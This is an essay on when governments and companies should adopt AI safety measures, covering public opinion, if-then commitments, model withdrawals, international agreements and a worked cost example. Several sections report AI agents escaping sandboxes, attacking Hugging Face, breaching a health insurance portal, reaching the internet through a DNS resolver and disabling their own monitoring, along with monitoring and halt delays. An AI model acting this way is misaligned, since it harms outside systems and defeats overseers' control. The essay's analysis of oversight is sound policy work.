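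These numbers suggest that giving up AI would be much more disruptive now than in 2023, when Bengio, Russell and others signed the letter asking for a pause. They are weaker evidence that changing AI would be disruptive. A rule that delayed the most powerful new models would leave today's chatbots running, and savers might hardly notice it. Users and investors may also dislike the technology they depend on. The public is using and investing in AI while telling pollsters that it wants the pace to slow.

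### Nineteen published incidents

Companies now publish cases in which their AI systems misbehaved. OpenAI had disclosed 19 by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October 2026). In one, an OpenAI agent got into a data portal belonging to Australia's public health insurance system in June, and the government did not learn of it until September (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, November 2026). *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

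The count of 19 can't show whether AI is getting more dangerous, because a company that starts publishing incidents will seem to have more of them. Also, nobody outside the company knows how many millions of tasks the agents completed without trouble.

Disclosure might keep people alert, because each case is a reminder, but it might also make such events seem routine. People judge a wrong less harshly when they have already read about it, and NASA's engineers came to regard burnt seals as normal even though they recorded every one. Disclosure can also make an event less sudden. When a company reports four cases at once, months later and in its own words, the news loses most of the suddenness that marks Birkland's focusing events.

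Aviation is an encouraging precedent. American pilots and air traffic controllers have reported enormous numbers of close calls to a NASA-run system since 1976, and neither the industry nor the public has become indifferent to crashes. People outside the airlines look for patterns in the reports and warn regulators. So publishing incidents frequently doesn't have to make people indifferent, provided somebody has a duty to act on them.

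So far the public shows no sign of boredom with the risks of AI. In mid-September, after Anthropic's disclosures, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans thought those risks very serious. This is weak evidence, because there was much other news about AI that month and disclosure is still new.

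An experiment could give a clearer answer. Researchers could text one group a summary of a minor AI incident every day for two weeks, as Pillai and colleagues did with corporate wrongdoing, and text a second group unrelated news. Both groups would then read about a new and much worse incident. If the first group judged it less serious than the second group did, or was less willing to support a rule, disclosure would be making people less concerned about AI incidents. If the first group judged it more serious, disclosure would be making people more concerned, as intended.

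Company records would show whether the experts are getting used to AI incidents, which may matter more. After the fifth incident of a kind, a company might still stop the work and find the cause, or it might have reclassified the behavior as expected. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) describes a case to watch. OpenAI said that agents which had weakened its safety monitoring might have been showing a "benign" excess of persistence, but also that it had no satisfying explanation.

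### Is AI a "normal technology"?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI is "normal technology". By this they meant that AI is a tool people can keep control of and that it will change society over decades. They did not mean that people are used to AI, or that it is minor, since they also count electricity as normal technology.

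Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on separating the invention of an AI method from its use. Engineers first have to turn the method into products, people have to change their habits to use them, and firms and laws have to adapt, all of which takes time. Factories had electric motors for nearly 40 years before productivity clearly rose, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Since benefits and harms come from use, Narayanan and Kapoor think society has many chances to shape them along the way. In their later newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they write that rejecting technological determinism is one of the essay's core premises, because the effects of powerful technologies arise from how people and machines interact.

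They cite the trading curbs that followed the 2010 flash crash as an example of society responding. But those curbs did not address the race for faster trading, so the example also shows how narrow such responses can be.

Critics think Narayanan and Kapoor chose the wrong comparison. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to their essay, concedes that they may be roughly right about how slowly the labor market will change by 2035. It argues that a change can arrive slowly and still be unlike any before it, because AI does some of the thinking that earlier tools only helped people do. It attributes slow adoption to institutions rather than to AI. The reply also cites programmers who now write little code by hand and new mathematical proofs by AI. AI has since settled far more famous mathematical problems. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of this, because they never claimed that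 AI methods would stop improving.

The disagreement is about whether AI can do great harm before most people use it. Slow adoption leaves time to make rules only if AI can't do such harm that early. Anthropic's four break-ins slightly support the critics, because they happened during testing and didn't depend on customers adopting anything.

The two sides also differ oddly over whether AI is inevitable. The reply describes AI as more frightening, yet it treats AI's spread as certain and argues that the United States and its allies should stay in charge of it because their rivals will not hold back. Narayanan and Kapoor are calmer and leave more to human choice, but they oppose drastic measures to stop AI. A reader of either side could easily conclude that AI is coming whatever anyone does.

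Jedlička expects a fight instead. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose wages or profits depend on the industry, opposed by people who have lost work or control over their lives. He points to hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to sabotage models by poisoning their training data, and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. The workers now under threat are often highly skilled, so they may organize better than the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. He coins the term "social singularity" for a break in social life that people bring about because they expect superhuman AI, whether or not it arrives.

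His forecast is plausible, but his historical cases are not encouraging for opponents, because the machine-breakers lost. He also acknowledges that current protests are too small to halt anything.

Opposition to AI may become large over data centers, because a town can refuse a building permit even if its residents feel powerless over AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, Americans opposed building a data center in their own community by 65 per cent to 24, and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) found in October that most people opposed more of them. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that data centers had become an issue in major races before the midterm elections. But 72 per cent of opponents in the Quinnipiac poll cited electricity costs, and 64 per cent cited water. Companies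 could meet the first objection by paying for their own power, and the opposition might then shrink without any change in AI.

### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

President Trump's statements about AI risk changed within two months in 2026. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, September 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, November 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*).

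The reason for the change is uncertain. Trump had reason to worry about votes, since Ortutay and Sanders report that 67 per cent of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, and there had been weeks of news about AI incidents. The shift was smaller than it sounds. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, November 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

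He seems to have changed his mind about whether AI is dangerous, but not about whether America can risk slowing down. His reason throughout has been that China would gain. This is the race argument for inevitability, and more evidence about danger does not refute it. The public finds it less compelling. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important aim of government, but fewer than half said that about competing with China.

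AI companies have changed their position too. In September 2026, leaders of companies that build the most advanced AI were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, whereas car dealers in the 1920s told the public that the automobile was here to stay. The AI leaders may be sincere, and established firms may also gain from rules that hold back newcomers. Either way, their calls make it harder to dismiss the idea of a slowdown as a fantasy of outsiders.

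### Inevitable and unsustainable at once

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is the closest measure of whether AI seems inevitable. It surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025 about "Expert-level AI", meaning systems that can pursue complex goals on their own as well as skilled people do. Seventy-five per cent expected somebody to develop it, and 15 per cent expected something to prevent it. Yet 56 per cent thought that nobody should ever develop it, or that nobody should do so before confirming that people could control it and make it safe.

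At least 31 per cent of the respondents must have held both views, since 75 and 56 add up to 131. They expected the technology but did not want it on the terms they thought likely. Nearly three-quarters of all respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved their systems safe.

One weakness of the survey is that its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Respondents also read that several large companies were already working on such systems, which may have raised the number who expected them. Those who expected someone to build such systems may still have thought it could be prevented.

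Even so, the survey's respondents don't seem to be reacting like Kay and colleagues' students, who minded a large tuition rise less when they thought it more likely. Among respondents who knew most about what AI can do, 86 per cent expected Expert-level AI, compared with 59 per cent of those who knew least. Those who knew most were also more likely to call its risks a good reason not to build it. The two groups differ in many ways, so the survey can't show whether expecting AI makes people more supportive of rules. But it does make it doubtful that Americans are persuading themselves to like AI because they think it is inevitable.

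Many people can probably see AI as both unsustainable and inevitable without contradicting themselves, because they hold the two beliefs about different things. They think AI in some form is here for good but that the present pace, or the present lack of rules, can't last. Most of the Americans who protested against cars around 1920 held a similar view, which leaves plenty of room for regulation.

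Others may hold both beliefs about the same thing, expecting that nobody will stop the race before it ends in disaster. This forecast is consistent but bleak, because it leaves people afraid and with no reason to act. The polls don't separate these two groups. A pollster could do so by asking people who expect advanced AI whether governments acting together could delay it by ten years, and then whether they would vote for a candidate who promised to try.

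## When should AI safety measures be taken?

Many Americans expect advanced AI to be introduced in ways they dislike. Whether rules can improve this depends partly on when governments and companies adopt them. Under the Collingridge dilemma, rules adopted early may address the wrong danger, while rules adopted late may be too expensive.

People tend to recommend one of four approaches to timing AI safety measures: acting before society comes to depend on AI, waiting until real harms show which rules are suitable, preparing now and acting when a warning sign agreed in advance appears, or letting AI spread while keeping every system easy to withdraw. A government can combine these approaches, and many detailed proposals do.

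### Acting early

Bengio and Russell signed a 2023 letter asking developers to pause before building anything more powerful than the best model of the day. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), urges Congress to start work at once on a law for the most advanced models. OpenAI, itself a leading developer, argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success.

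The main argument for acting early is that safety rules are easier to follow before people depend on a technology. A hospital that is only considering an AI system for reading scans can meet a strict rule by changing its plans. After ten years of using the system and training fewer radiologists, the same hospital might have to cancel appointments to comply.

But early rules are guesses. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused its monitoring on the work it thought riskiest, the internal use of its best models and their main training runs. In July 2026 its agents escaped during security tests, which the monitoring did not always cover. If the company that built the agents misjudged where trouble would start, legislators writing rules in 2023 would probably have done no better.

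Supporters of early action can reply that the first rules need not depend on predicting the danger correctly. Rules that require developers to test models, keep records and report incidents are useful whatever the danger turns out to be, and they produce the evidence needed to set stricter limits.

### Waiting for evidence

At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance argued for waiting. He said that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) raises another concern, that American limits on releasing and exporting models will hand Chinese companies a victory.

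The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, opposes licensing in particular. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests unreleased models, and Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part voluntarily since 2024. The institute thinks companies could share their new models with the center a few weeks before release, which would need no new law. It warns that any mandatory checkpoint will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it.

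Waiting for evidence works only if it arrives in time and somebody sees it. An Australian official who was waiting in July 2026 would have missed the June break-in at the health insurance portal, because the government did not yet know about it. The first clear evidence could also be a disaster that nobody can undo.

Those who prefer to wait can argue that most AI harms will start small, and that a bad rule can become entrenched too. This argument is strong for harms such as poor medical advice or clumsy automated hiring, where courts and regulators can compensate people and correct the practice, but weak for a harm that might be large the first time it happens.

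### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specific measure if a specific sign of danger appears. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, argued for such commitments in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. For example, a developer might promise that if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the developer will not release the model until it can reliably block such help.

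Promises to take safety measures if a warning sign appears are attractive partly because people who disagree about the danger can agree on them. A company that thinks the danger will never come expects never to have to take the measures. It also has less at stake when it chooses the warning sign than it will after spending billions on a model that shows it.

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, found thresholds of this kind in the policies of nine companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. If it reaches "Critical", OpenAI must have such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

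Governments can prepare in the same way. Trump's executive order of June 2026 rules out mandatory licensing, but it also sets up a government benchmark for measuring when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, as *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out. A later mandatory rule would need such a benchmark.

The weakness of company commitments is that the firm that would lose out by stopping also decides whether it has to. At OpenAI, a staff group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can approve or reject the recommendation. The requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk also leaves the leaders a lot of discretion. Laws and outside testers can limit some of it. In May 2026 OpenAI published an account of how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier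 AI Act and the European Union's code of practice. The California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them decide most of its contents.

### Keeping systems easy to withdraw

Collingridge preferred decisions that are easy to correct. For AI, that could mean releasing a model to a few customers first, keeping the older model or the human procedure available, and giving a regulator a narrow power to suspend a system, similar to the conditions in Waymo's permits.

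Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves, anyone can keep a copy and nobody can recall it. In August 2026 the Trump administration completed guidelines on voluntary government testing before release. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports that they leave out American models with published weights. The models that are hardest to withdraw therefore get the least checking before release. The government may think the risk is small because such models are usually less capable than the best closed ones, but that gap could shrink.

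Businesses object that they can't build on a product that may be withdrawn suddenly. Guaranteeing an older model as a fallback addresses much of this objection, but the fallback costs money to maintain, and a company has little reason to pay for it before anything goes wrong. Whoever can withdraw a system may also abuse that power, so how it is designed matters as much as whether it exists.

### A worked example

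A hypothetical example shows when each timing is worthwhile. Suppose an AI system has probability p of causing a severe harm, valued at 100. Acting early costs 8 whether or not the danger is real, and averts 60 of the harm. Acting late averts only 25 and costs 15, because people depend on the system by then, but the government bears this cost only if the harm appears. Preparing averts 45. It costs 1 now, for tests and a drafted rule, and another 5 if the sign of danger appears. For now, assume that the sign appears if and only if the harm is coming.

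On average, acting early is worth 60p − 8. Acting late is worth p × (25 − 15), which is 10p. Preparing is worth p × (45 − 5) − 1, which is 40p − 1.

| Probability of the harm | Act early | Act late | Prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | −6.8 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 20 per cent | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| 50 per cent | 22 | 5 | 19 |

Preparing is the best choice when p, the probability of harm, is between about 3 and 35 per cent. Two people who accept every cost in the example can therefore still disagree about timing because they disagree about how likely the harm is.

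The figure for preparing holds only if somebody acts on the sign when it appears. Suppose that with probability q nobody does, because officials think AI can't be stopped and that a pause would only help a rival. Preparing is then worth 40p(1 − q) − 1, which is 7 − 8q at p = 0.2. Acting early is still worth 4, so it is better when q exceeds 0.375. If the government could still act late after ignoring the sign, preparing would be worth 7 − 6q, and acting early would be better when q exceeded 0.5.

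A belief that AI is inevitable can strengthen the case for acting early, because a legislature may be too resigned to use a trigger in five years. But this holds only if the early rule can pass, and the legislature may already be too resigned to pass it.

False alarms matter less. At p = 0.2, acting early is better than preparing only if the warning sign also appears in more than three-quarters of the cases where no harm is coming.

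The example also shows how much easy withdrawal is worth. If a built-in way to switch the system off cut the cost of acting late from 15 to 5, acting late would be worth 20p instead of 10p. At p = 0.2, a government that plans to wait should be willing to pay up to 2 for that feature.

The example's biggest weakness is that nobody knows p for AI, and Collingridge would have objected to assigning it a value. The example also judges choices by their average result. If the harm were human extinction, a government might reasonably accept a worse average in return for a smaller chance of extinction. The example leaves out other countries, whose systems might cause the harm whatever this government did, and, unless the 8 covers them, the benefits people lose when a useful system arrives late. The cost of acting late would also rise from 15 each year as more people came to rely on the system.

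### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's if-then commitment faced a serious test on 20 July 2026, when the company discovered that its agents had broken out of a sandbox, a test environment walled off from the internet, and were attacking Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Thousands of agents had escaped and hundreds had joined the attack, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI immediately stopped the research runs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. In late July it began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release.

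On 7 August OpenAI decided that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this on 1 September. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

The passage in OpenAI's framework that defines this threshold requires safeguards during development but does not mention a pause, although Fortune (2026) reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at this point. The July pause also began before the finding about Astra, so an accident seems to have prompted it. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though it also said the attack had shown how urgent they were.

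The finding did lead OpenAI to take a narrower measure. It began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, not only the model's training and evaluation. The company estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

OpenAI also announced that it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. A company that rewrites a rule the first time it applies may be learning, or it may be loosening its standards to accommodate a problem, as NASA did with the shuttle's seals. Outsiders can tell which by checking whether the new version is stricter or looser than the old one in the same circumstances. The changes OpenAI announced that August mostly made the framework stricter.

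The new safeguards soon failed. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access reached a DNS resolver, which turns website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI paused again. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again in the future. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that the second pause ended on 1 October, that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

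Those 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order. Under the August procedures, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a problem, and staff then had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. An agent attacking another company could do a lot of damage in that hour.

OpenAI's two pauses are evidence against the belief that no company in a race can stop. They are weak evidence about long pauses, because each lasted about two weeks or less and OpenAI could resume without falling far behind. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed asking rival companies to join a voluntary pause, but Siddiqui thought agreement might be difficult (*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026).

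Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion in August. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) reports that Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and called a pause unnecessary as long as its safeguards held. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems, though because of a configuration error rather than an escape. The two companies had broadly similar commitments and had incidents in the same period, but only one paused. Either their safety differed enough to justify different decisions, or neither had defined clearly enough which signs of danger should trigger a pause.

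### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The US government took the opposite approach in June, restricting two models after release without having published a threshold. Trump's order of 2 June asked companies to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same underlying capabilities, though Fable has more safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic suspended both for everyone that day because the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including its own employees.

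The government feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, meaning trick them into bypassing their safeguards. In late June it let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and that government researchers tested it. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day.

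Withdrawal was possible, and the repair took less than three weeks, but the conditions were unusually favorable. The models had been public for three days, the controls did not affect Anthropic's older models, and one company held all the copies. The same order would have been much more disruptive two years later, once customers had built their procedures around the models.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* (2026) called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold, and said it created uncertainty for customers everywhere. The Defense Department was already in a dispute with Anthropic, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the government was worried about safety or punishing the company. A Harvard Law Review essay argued that using export law for this purpose stretched it.

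On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a wider release in July. The Center for American Progress calls the result a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. Just Security had argued that the government could not lawfully require permits without a statute authorizing them. Anthropic and OpenAI both complied before a court had settled that question.

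These events support the James Madison Institute's warning that a checkpoint becomes a political tool. They also undermine its remedy, because the checkpoint appeared without a licensing law, and a law might have constrained the government more. The Center for American Progress proposes letting the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, provided it discloses the restriction and courts can review it.

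The new framework is still secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that nobody outside the process knows which models it covers, who may read it, or whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. Officials can use an unpublished threshold, but voters can't tell whether a model crossed it and officials did nothing. If the secrecy lasts, companies may get used to asking permission without anyone having agreed what the permission is for.

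### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The document sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

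The missing signatures weaken some measures more than others. A warning about how one company's agents escaped helps every other company that hears it, even if Google never joins. A promise to pause is much less useful when the strongest rivals have not made it, so it made sense for a partial group to start with alerts. The larger gap is that the Call does not specify which signs of danger should make a company stop, so a company could report ten escapes in a year and carry on without breaking its promises.

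Three weeks later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Britain had declined to sign the 2025 Paris declaration on AI, partly because of national security concerns.

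The proposal has some advantages, since a scheduled G20 presidency gives Britain time to draft a text and the group includes both the United States and China. But according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law. Britain might then wait years for an agreement, although it could legislate now for companies operating in its own market.

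"Humans must always keep control" is also hard to enforce, because a government can claim to be in control until it plainly isn't. The compact would be closer to an if-then commitment if it specified what counts as losing control. It might require developers to halt training whenever they cannot stop all their agents within ten minutes of an alarm.

### Which measures have to come first

Some safety measures only need to be in place before people depend on AI, but others have to come much earlier. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from internal tests, so a rule that applied only once a product reached customers would not have covered them.

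| Measure | Latest time to start | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Containment and monitoring of agents | Before training or testing | Agents can do harm before anyone depends on them |
| Review of plans to publish weights | Before publication | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Power to suspend a system, with court review | Before wide dependence | Users and investors will later resist it |
| Backup procedures in hospitals, banks and power grids | Before wide dependence | Staff lose the skills to work without AI |
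| Refusal of broad legal exemptions | Before wide dependence | Companies build their business on an exemption |
| Incident reporting | Now, though a later start still helps | Nobody can fully recover unreported cases |
| Exact limits and thresholds | Draft now and adjust later | The right numbers depend on evidence |
| Rules for uses with small, visible harms | After the harms appear | Courts and regulators can correct them |

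Section 230 shows why exemptions belong in the middle of the table, because Congress has barely managed to change it. Declining to give AI companies similar protection from lawsuits would disrupt little today, but removing that protection in 2040 might threaten products that millions of people use every day.

Backup procedures are easy to neglect because they look wasteful while the AI works. A bank that keeps a few employees who can approve loans by hand pays their salaries every year for a skill it may never need. Without them, suspending a faulty AI system would stop the bank from lending, so a regulator would be tempted to leave the system running.

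Some deadlines depend on what attackers can do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (2026) describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which people who protect computer systems can use the best AI models to find and repair flaws before equally capable models are widely available. OpenAI sells these models, so it has an interest in urging everyone to use them soon. But the point is sound, since a hospital that repairs its software after an attack has already lost its patients' records.

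Measures at the bottom of the table can wait without much loss. If AI tutors give poor lessons, schools can switch to better ones the following term, and a rule written after a year of complaints will probably be better than one written now. Waiting is reasonable in this case because the people harmed will notice, the harm will be limited, and schools can still change course if they have kept their teachers.
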